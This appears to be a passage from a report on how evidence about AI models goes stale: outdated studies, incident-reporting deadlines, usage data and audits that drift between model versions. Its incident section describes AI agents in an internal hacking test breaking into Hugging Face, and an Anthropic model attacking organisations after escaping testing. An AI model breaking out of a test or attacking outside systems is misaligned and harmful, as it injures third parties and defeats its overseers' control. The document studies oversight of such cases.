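| Gap | Points | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a stated test date | 3.52 | 3 |
| All scored papers, test assumed 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 9 |
| All scored papers, compared with the frontier at publication where the test date is unknown | 14.84 | 13 |
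| Growth of the gap per year | 4.07 | 3.5 |

The 13-month figure is the most useful for someone reading a new paper because it includes the time the paper spent waiting for publication. For an older paper, the time since publication has to be added to the 13 months.

Converting the 10.45-point gap into nine months gives only a rough estimate. The frontier moves in jumps when developers release new models, and many of the papers describe tests from before September 2024, when the rate of growth was different. Gringras and Salahshoor put growth over the whole period of their audit at about 12.5 points a year, which would make the gap ten months. Epoch AI found growth of only 6 points a year among models without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. At that rate, the gap would be 21 months. Where researchers chose the weaker of two models from the same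 period, the gap has little to do with time.

### How a result about one model becomes a claim about "AI"

In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, 52.5% of the abstracts contained a conclusion about AI or language models in general, although the studies had tested particular models. The odds of such a conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication. Some of these conclusions may be justified, because the audit counted one based on many leading models the same way as one based on a single weak model.

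One paper describes how a misleading claim could spread. Researchers test GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor or official who reads only the headline cannot tell that it concerns one small model tested without those aids.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, pointed out that participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time of the article, ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2. The researchers named the models in their paper, so anyone who checked it could have seen which ones were tested.

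Gringras and Salahshoor did not check whether policy documents used any of the studies, so their audit does not show how often officials repeat such claims. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is one documented case in which a study influenced an official decision, and there a claim about diagnosis was extended to prescription renewal. An overseer would also need to know whether the pilot used the same version as the study.

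Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in ECI gap between papers with negative and positive conclusions. An overseer should therefore check the age of the models in favourable studies as carefully as in unfavourable ones.

### How to read a study of an AI model

Five checks will usually show how much a paper can support:

1. Find the exact model. "ChatGPT" is not enough, and the abstract may leave out the version. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail in the title or abstract of only half of the randomised trials that named a model, so look in the methods section.
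2. Find the date of the test. If the paper gives only the date when the journal received it, most of the tests probably took place earlier. Authors do sometimes add a model during revision: in 11 of 556 articles in *When Technology Outruns Science*, the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript.
3. Check the settings, including reasoning mode, tools, prompts and the number of runs. If an AI model graded the answers, note its version too. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, found that newer graders gave consistently lower scores to the very same answers, with especially large drops for empathy and active listening.
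4. Compare the conclusion with the test. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a good model for wording. Its authors name four OpenAI models, date the experiments to March to June 2025, and decline to claim that newer models are equally unstable. They do say that the unreliability of a single run does not depend on the model, which goes further than four models can establish.
5. Look for a test of a newer model. Only three of Iacono's 40 records clearly included one as an update.

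If nobody has tested a newer model, the overseer can ask for a small retest. Iacono suggests choosing the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline results and dangerous failures. Ideally the tester would rerun the old model alongside the new one, since otherwise a different score might come from a different set-up, but old models are often unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study could no longer be queried by 17 August 2026.

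A paper that does not identify the model or give the test date can help an overseer decide what to test, but it cannot show how a current model behaves.

### Findings that age slowly

The Oxford result is plausibly one of the longer-lasting findings Iacono has in mind, because people may keep describing their symptoms badly whichever model they use. But a newer model that asked better follow-up questions could reduce the harm.

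Retests give some evidence about which findings last. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), researchers used language models to measure features of call transcripts, then repeated the work with successor models from September 2026. The older models' estimates of a transcript's length had ranged from a tenth of the true figure to three times it. The newer ones stayed between about half the true figure and the full amount. But their ratings of evasive language still had almost no correlation with a traditional measure: it went from 0.08 to 0.06 for OpenAI's models and from 0.14 to 0.11 for Google's. The finding about counting had gone out of date within one model generation, while the disagreement about evasiveness remained. (It does not show which measure is right.)

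Comparisons between methods may also stay valid longer than scores. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) repeated an earlier study of prompts for writing code. Success rates on the same 195 tasks were five to eight percentage points lower than in the original, but the three techniques ranked in the same order. Prompts with worked examples still did best, though their lead over plain prompts shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3. An overseer could still use the earlier study to choose a technique, but not to estimate how much it would help.

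### Whether a reporting checklist would help

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for authors. It covers the model and test date, the choice of model within its family, the settings, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it fails any of three core items: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper claims to describe (such as the frontier or an ordinary deployed product), and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers.

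That is a small burden for information that authors often omit. Only 21.2% of the full texts on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. For an overseer, though, the core items omit the date of the test, which is the most important detail after the model's name. Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess that date for most of their own sample. The checklist's separate specification does make a missing date or model version a ground for rejection, but it drops the other two core items. The authors acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. The best solution would be to require the version, the date and the reasoning mode, and leave the level of capability to reviewers, who have to judge the conclusion anyway.

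Journals would also have to enforce the checklist. Medical guidelines already call for similar details, but papers report them unevenly. In an audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, 96.9% reported the model version, but only 50.9% reported the date of the queries and 6.3% reported whether the model had web access. Nobody has yet shown that VERSIO-AI would lead to more complete reporting.

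Even a complete checklist describes the test only as it was when it was run. Iacono proposes adding a note when the journal accepts the paper, listing newer models and the conclusions they might affect, as well as a date or event that would prompt a retest. The note would take authors little effort and would be especially useful to overseers, who often read a paper long after its authors have moved on to other work.

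## Incident reports and usage statistics

Tests show how a model behaves when somebody is looking for faults. Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, and usage statistics indicate how many people those problems could reach. Both tend to arrive late and often don't specify the exact model.

An incident can go through five stages before it affects a decision. It happens, somebody discovers it, the company reports it, a public database adds it, and a regulator acts. Many incidents never get past the first two. For a regulator who relies on the company's report, the reporting delay has two parts:

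reporting delay = (occurrence to discovery) + (discovery to report)

Legal deadlines limit only the second part.

### The reporting deadlines

| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becoming aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
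| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovering the incident or the danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |

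Under Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a company could know about a breach for weeks before learning that its own model was involved, and the five-day reporting period would start only when it learned this. The New York wording, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces, makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by putting off a conclusion. But a developer that never checks its logs may never learn the facts that start the 72-hour reporting period.

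If a developer discovers a breach, and its own model's part in it, 60 days after the breach begins, the reporting deadline is day 63 under the New York rule, day 65 under the EU Code and day 75 under the Californian rule. Discovering both a month earlier would bring each deadline forward by 30 days, more than the 12 days between New York's deadline and California's.

The EU Code addresses slow discovery too, by requiring its signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report them. Early discovery also preserves evidence. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* relays the European Commission's concern that the signs before an incident are often scattered, and that companies may lose or overwrite them before they know anything is wrong.

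An incident report can arrive on time without naming the model involved. The EU Code requires the first report to name the model and give the incident's start and end dates. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the matching form to 4 November 2025. A full analysis of the cause can wait until the final report, which is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. Until then, the company must provide updates at least every four weeks. According to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but the law does not require a field for the model's name.

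Other overseers will learn even less from California's incident reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and that even the copies for legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The state's Office of Emergency Services will instead produce a yearly summary, and its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. If a developer discovers an incident on 10 January 2027, the first summary to include it may come out 356 days later. Because the summary will not include names, a hospital could not tell from it whether the incident involved the model the hospital uses.

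The deadlines also apply only to incidents that meet a narrow definition, which California, New York and Illinois share. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report before anyone can judge these points, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on them. An event in July 2026 supports their objection.

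### The intrusion into Hugging Face

That month, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them in an internal test of hacking ability, with the company's usual cyber safeguards turned off. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

The table counts days from 13 July, the end of the period that outside investigators later examined.

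| Date in 2026 | Incident and response | OpenAI's releases | Days from 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Related activity begins | | |
| 26 June | | GPT-5.6, limited preview | −17 |
| 9 July | Intrusion under way, or about to begin | GPT-5.6, full system card | −4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible | | 8 |
| 6 August | | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | 24 |
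| 10 August | A California official says the incident fell below the reporting threshold | | 28 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | | 44 |
| 3 September | | GPT-6 Astra, phased release begins | 52 |
| 17 September | Press reports trace related activity back to May | | 66 |
| October | The European Commission asks OpenAI for information | | |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | | 126 |
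| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing a formal investigation | | 144 |

KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cites a Reuters account that about a week passed before OpenAI noticed.

Later reports suggest a longer delay. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) put the first related activity nearly two months before the main intrusion. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) described several warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on, and Mission Local reported that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. When a 15-day deadline would expire depends on which event a lawyer treats as the discovery. If the incident began in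 May and OpenAI discovered it in July, discovery took about two months, but if the detection in May counts as discovery, the deadline would have expired before the main intrusion began.

No deadline applied in California, where an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

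Under the EU's Code, a company that learned on 16 July that its model was involved would have had until 21 July to send the AI Office a first report. But the AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the exemption covered these incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission said it had so far only requested information and was still studying the replies. The inquiry also covers Anthropic, whose model attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during testing. Formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January.

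*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period they examined as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gave it as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, and Mission Local also reported that the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour during the intrusion, but it can't establish when the company should have noticed.

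OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight days later, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 3 September in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Anyone who wants to apply the investigators' findings to Astra first needs to ask OpenAI whether the unreleased model in the incident was an early version of Astra, and how the two differ.

When California sued, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported, a newer model, Astra, had been out for 74 days. Its release matters little for the lawsuit, because the attorney general has to establish how OpenAI acted in the months up to July. But it is very important to a bank deciding in November whether OpenAI's current agents are safe to use. The bank could still learn from the incident that OpenAI had been slow to notice its agents' behaviour, but it would need newer evidence on whether the company had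 fixed the problem.

Faster reports would help with the second kind of decision. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported METR's view that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. Where detailed reporting would interfere with the response to an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report later. This order seems right, provided the notice names the model, which a company can usually identify long before it understands the cause.

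### What the public databases contain

Overseers who don't receive companies' reports can use public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public, and its editors group articles about the same event into one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds cases in news coverage automatically. The monitor's influence may grow, since the European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act would follow the OECD's framework wherever possible.

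Because both collections rely heavily on published accounts, an incident that a company does not disclose may never appear in them. Mission Local reported another incident from May 2026, involving a German website, that became public only months later, when Reuters reported it.

The Hugging Face case shows how much an entry might have to change. The incident was first publicly disclosed on 16 July. Until 21 July, an editor could have described an attack by an AI agent but could not have known from the disclosures that OpenAI's models were responsible. The activity in May became widely known only in September. A search for OpenAI in a copy of the database downloaded on 20 July would have missed the incident, even if an editor had added it on 16 July.

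No widely used estimate exists of how late entries in these two collections usually are, or how often they identify the model version. An overseer can make a rough one from a sample of relevant entries by recording four things for each:

- when the incident happened;
- when someone first reported it publicly;
- when the entry appeared;
- the most precise model name in the entry or its sources.

The sample used to estimate reporting delay should come from incidents at least a year old. The database includes last month's incidents only if somebody reported them quickly, so a recent sample would make the delay look much too short. Even an older sample leaves out incidents that nobody ever reported.

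### Correcting for late reports

Recent months always look safer than they were, because some reports haven't arrived yet. Epidemiologists and insurers have the same problem with late reports of infections and accidents. The simplest correction divides the number of reports so far by the share that has normally arrived by this point:

estimated incidents = reports so far / share normally reported by now

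Suppose past records show that 40% of a month's incidents are reported within one month of its end, 70% within two and 90% within three. All the numbers here are invented. At the end of July, an overseer has these reports:

| Month of incident | Reports so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| May | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| June | 12 | 40% | 30 |

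The corrected figures show no change in incidents since April, although the raw counts fell by more than half. The estimate for June is much less certain than the one for April. Even if the 40% is exactly right, 12 reports could easily result by chance from as few as 20 incidents or as many as 45. An overseer should give this range along with the estimate, and update both when more reports arrive.

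The correction assumes that people report incidents as quickly as they used to. Suppose a new law raises the share reported within a month from 40% to 60%, while the true number of incidents stays at 30. The overseer receives 18 reports within the month, divides by the old 40% and gets 45. Incidents seem to have risen by half, although only the speed of reporting has changed. This could happen in New York in 2027, when the 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect.

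A new model can cause the opposite error if its mistakes are subtler and users take longer to notice them. If only 20% of its incidents are reported within a month, 30 incidents produce 6 reports. The old correction, which assumes that 40% are reported, gives an estimate of 15, so the new model looks twice as safe as it is. If the developer monitors the new model more closely, the error could go the other way, so the overseer can't assume its direction.

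The total also doesn't show which model the missing reports concern. If OpenAI replaced a model in mid-June, for example, the 18 incidents still missing from June's count could involve either version. Separate estimates for each model would be better, but they require enough reports to calculate a share and past records that name the model. For the first few months after a release, an overseer may do better to publish the raw count, mark it as incomplete, and ask the developer directly for reports of serious incidents.

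Correcting incident counts for late reporting gives an estimate of how many incidents will eventually be reported, not how many occurred. If companies report only half of their incidents, even a perfect correction will produce half the true number.

### Dating usage statistics

Usage figures raise similar questions about when someone collected the data, when they published it and which models it covers.

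*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), by economists at OpenAI and several universities, studied messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so when the paper appeared that September, all the messages in it predated the newest model. The paper also left out business accounts, which makes it a poor guide to how banks or hospitals use ChatGPT.

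The January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report from Anthropic, sampled conversations from one week in mid-November 2025, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 days after that week ended, so the data do not show any effect of the new model. Readers can see exactly which period the data cover, but that week may not be typical.

Official surveys usually give much less information about models. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks companies every two weeks whether they have used AI recently, but not which model. In late 2025 the bureau broadened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, so part of the rise in reported use at that point came from the new wording. A new reporting law can raise the number of recorded incidents in the same way.

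| Source | Collection period | Published | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | May 2024 to June 2025 | September 2025 | Models in consumer ChatGPT before GPT-5 |
| Anthropic Economic Index, January 2026 | One week in November 2025 | January 2026 | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Census Bureau survey | Successive two-week periods | Regularly, soon after collection | Not recorded |

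Of the three, the survey best tracks how many American businesses use AI, but it is the least useful for estimating how many people a fault in one model could affect. For that estimate, an overseer can ask the provider how many requests each model snapshot receives per month.

A usage figure can be badly out of date within a few months. In April 2026, the House chairmen cited estimates of Chinese models' share of AI workloads that stopped at the end of 2025. The share had been rising by an average of about 2.4 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would have been nearly ten points higher by the time they cited it. Growth may equally have slowed, so the end date of the data belongs next to the figure.

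### Incident rates that mix two models

A count of incidents means little without the amount of use, but dividing the published incident count by the published amount of use can produce a rate that isn't accurate for any model. In an invented example, a company uses model A throughout June and replaces it with model B on 1 July. For simplicity, every incident is reported in the month after it happens.

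| | June, model A | July, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4 million | 20 million |
| Incidents that occurred | 12 | 60 |
| Month the reports arrive | July | August |
| Actual rate per million tasks | 3 | 3 |

At the end of July, the overseer has 12 new incident reports, which are about model A, and a usage figure of 20 million tasks, which were done by model B. Dividing the incidents by the tasks gives 0.6 incidents per million tasks. If the overseer compares this with model A's true rate of 3 per million, model B looks five times safer, even though both models have the same rate.

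The remedy is to match reports and tasks by model and by the date of the incident, not the date of the report. This is harder when customers use both models at once and the reports don't say which was responsible. Splitting those incidents in proportion to use assumes that both models are equally safe, so the result can't be used to compare them. For example, a model that handled 40% of the tasks would be assigned 40% of the incidents, whatever its actual share.

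Dividing the Hugging Face intrusion by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a meaningful rate, because the agents were running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards and some used a model that no customer had. The number of similar internal tests would be a more relevant denominator, but only OpenAI could supply it. The incident is better evidence that such a failure can happen than of how often it does, so it may be a reason for new tests.

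### How long people keep using older models

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, much of the older evidence should stay relevant. People change their habits slowly, and an organisation that has trained its staff on one model and built software around it has good reasons to keep using it. A year-old incident record may then describe the model a hospital still uses.

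When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Almost everyone had moved on within six months, but many had no choice, because OpenAI had changed the default and free users could not switch back. The speed of the change reflects how quickly a provider can replace a model more than how quickly people change their habits. Still, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was probably hundreds of thousands of people, enough for a serious fault in GPT-4o to matter.

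Scientists keep older models for longer, and often submit papers on models that already have a successor. But the 23% drop that Trišović found in a model's active life with each later release year points to faster replacement here too. If a model from one year stayed in active use for 24 months, one from two years later would last about 14. (The 24 months are invented; the calculation is 24 × 0.77 × 0.77.)

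When businesses run their own copy of an open-weight model, no provider can count their requests, so an overseer can't learn about them from OpenAI's or Anthropic's usage figures. Even customers of one provider can be using different versions of a model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

The argument from slow change is weakest for rare, severe harm. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. In the Hugging Face incident, an unreleased model harmed an outside company while most organisations were still using older models, so slow adoption elsewhere did not prevent the harm.

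For everyday errors, an overseer can calculate how much the old evidence still covers. Suppose a hospital group sends 70% of its requests to an older model, which makes 3 serious errors per 1,000 requests, and 30% to a new one whose error rate nobody has measured. If the new model's rate could plausibly be anything from 1 to 9 per 1,000, the overall rate lies between

(0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 1) = 2.4 per 1,000

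and

(0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 9) = 4.8 per 1,000.

If the hospital can accept 5 errors per 1,000 overall, the old evidence is enough for now, even on the pessimistic assumption. But if the new model's share rises to half, the upper figure becomes 6 per 1,000, so the hospital needs to measure the new model's error rate before continuing.

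## How audit results expire

An organisation that doesn't want to wait for incident reports can commission an audit. The auditor sends requests to a model, or studies decisions it has already made, and measures one property, such as whether the model scores men and women alike. The result describes that property in the model offered under one name on the dates of the test. People then rely on the result for much longer, often a year, during which the provider may change or withdraw the model.

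### How long the law accepts an audit

Under New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021), employers can rely on the required bias audit of their screening software for one year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, usually by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9.

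The one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, but the data can be much older. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) normally requires the auditor to use records of the tool's past decisions. In one of the rule's examples, an employer supplies three years of records. The oldest decisions would be about four years old on the last day the employer could rely on that audit.

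If the vendor replaced the model inside the tool during those three years, the audit mixes two models. In this invented example, the change came six months before the audit:

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first 30 months | 1,250 of 2,500 (50%) | 1,200 of 2,500 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Model B, last 6 months | 250 of 500 (50%) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 0.70 |
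| All three years | 1,500 of 3,000 (50%) | 1,375 of 3,000 (46%) | 0.92 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.92 while using a model with a ratio of 0.70. The city department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lets auditors limit the period an audit covers if they explain why, so an auditor who knew when the model changed could use only the later decisions. But the employer doesn't have to publish the model version, so a job applicant could not tell whether the auditor had done this.

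Many employers may not have even a yearly audit. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every audit published under the law by early November 2024 and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though some of the others may not use tools the law covers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

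The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor will examine the developer's internal controls and its compliance with duties such as publishing a safety framework, but does not have to test how any model behaves. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days of receiving them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

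A new release affects an audit of a developer's procedures less than an audit of a model, because the procedures may stay the same. But since such an audit doesn't test the model itself, a bank can't learn from it whether the latest model is biased. Anthropic published system cards for four launches between June and September 2026, so a yearly audit could easily span several models.

### The same audit, repeated after a year

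*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long an audit of a model's behaviour stays accurate. Language models from five providers played a venture capitalist deciding whether to invest in a start-up and how many euros to offer. Every request described the same start-up, an AI tool for learning languages. Only the founder's name, gender and university varied.

The design used 36 names from six origin groups. Each name appeared with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). That gives 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 requests.

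| Date | Models tested | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | The one model still available, four successors and Claude Fable 5.1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | Six models, on six start-ups each | 194,400 |

The main measure was the elite premium, the average amount offered to founders from elite universities minus the average offered to the others, with a refusal counted as zero. Facchini also expressed it as Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size:

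d = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation of the amounts)

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The premium suited the study because it was large enough for a change to stand out from random variation. Facchini does not claim the premium is unfair, since an elite degree might predict success.

### A model that kept its name

Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later by the same route. Facchini requested the same dated snapshot both times and used identical prompts. GPT-4.1 still favoured elite founders, but the premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the effect size (d) fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Five weeks later, d was 0.38.

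Other preferences changed more. In 2025 GPT-4.1 offered more to founders with French names than to those with White American names (d = 0.30), and in 2026 that difference was gone. The penalty for having attended a Chinese university shrank by 60%, and the penalty for a British one by 79%.

Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), but the evidence for a change in any single effect is weaker. A model may react to a particular name, so 150 requests about the same founder's name are not 150 independent observations. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the independent units and corrected for the nine comparisons, no single change remained statistically significant. A further test ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite premium.

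Facchini's conclusion that the audit no longer described the model is fair for the full set of figures, but too strong for the main finding. A fund relying on the 2025 audit in 2026 would still have been right that GPT-4.1 favoured elite founders, but would probably have been wrong if it used the figure for French names.

### Four models and their successors

Facchini also compared each 2025 model with the successor its provider offered in September 2026. Both OpenAI models were available on the same day, so the table uses GPT-4.1's 2026 result.

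| Provider | Original | Successor | Premium in euros | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 | Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Mistral's premium fell in euros while its d more than doubled, because the newer model's offers varied much less:

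- Large 2411: 24,084 / 106,000 ≈ 0.23
- Large 2512: 19,691 / 39,000 ≈ 0.50

Mistral's bias grew when measured by d but shrank when measured in euros. A repeat audit therefore needs to use the same measure as the original, and should preferably report both measures.

DeepSeek's premium for elite founders also shifted from larger offers to more frequent funding. V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and offered them about €30,000 more when it invested. V4 Pro funded them 33 points more often but offered about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have found that the gap in offers had fallen by more than two thirds, even though the overall gap had more than doubled.

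Across all nine effects, every successor differed from its original. On the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. In three of the pairs, the two models were tested a year apart, so the new model may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's pair avoids this problem, but the difference in its elite premium was not significant after correction. This uncertainty matters more to a researcher than to an overseer who wants to know whether last year's audit fits this year's model, whatever caused the difference.

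### How much results vary within a few weeks

Facchini repeated the September 2026 tests in October. Three of the models showed no significant change. Google had replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash in the meantime, and the new version had a d of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for the old one. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 although the model's name had not changed, and the increase remained significant.

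GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, from 0.34 in September to 0.17 in October. It had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini attributes the October result to the model's instability rather than to drift. One repeat per model is too few to establish how much variation is normal.

A confidence interval based on one day's requests accounts for random variation among those requests, but not for differences between days. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's premium in September ran from 0.29 to 0.40, yet the October estimate was far below that range. An auditor could get a more realistic range by spreading the same number of requests over several weeks.

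The results also depended on the choice of start-up. In October the six models judged five more start-ups, in fields including logistics, bookkeeping and second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium was statistically supported in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and start-up, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average d across the six start-ups was 0.17, compared with 0.72 for Claude.

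For the other five models, the premium for one start-up could be 1.6 to 2.7 times the premium for another. An audit that used a language-learning start-up would therefore tell an energy technology fund little about how biased its own model is, even if the provider had changed nothing. However, the models judged the start-ups in a fixed order, so some of this variation may be due to time passing during the test.

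### Version drift and product drift

Either version drift or product drift can invalidate an audit. Version drift can come from changes to the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings.

| | Version drift | Product drift |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider changes | How it serves the same model | The model that the name stands for |
| Example | Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 | Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026 |
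| Whether outsiders can date it | Seldom | Usually, from a changelog or retirement notice |

Product drift affected three of Facchini's four original models. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral retired Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI withdrew DeepSeek V3.1 from the service Facchini had used. V3.1 is an open-weight model, so a company with its own copy could have kept using both the model and the old audit.

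GPT-4.1's change looks like version drift, because Facchini requested a dated snapshot. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. But no document shows that such a change happened between the two tests, and Facchini could not rule out that OpenAI had replaced the model behind the name. The 2025 responses also contained no record of which model had produced them, so Facchini had to rely on the saved program code to show that they came from GPT-4.1.

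In a comparison that Facchini cites, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found that the models' handling of mathematics, sensitive questions and code had changed greatly. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it had updated them. Another team later compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managers' decisions and found the answers largely consistent. Both results concern models from several generations ago, but they fit newer evidence that an update can change some behaviours and not others.

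### A lasting bias and short-lived evidence

The elite premium was positive in all 16 model-runs that used the language-learning pitch, which covered ten models, with a d between 0.17 and 0.88. Facchini attributes this to a bias shared by a whole class of models, perhaps because developers train them on similar records of past investment. In this account, a replacement model from the same class would still have the bias, but the old measurement would not apply to it because each audit describes only one model.

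The theory combines two questions: whether the fault is peculiar to one model, and who decides when the model changes.

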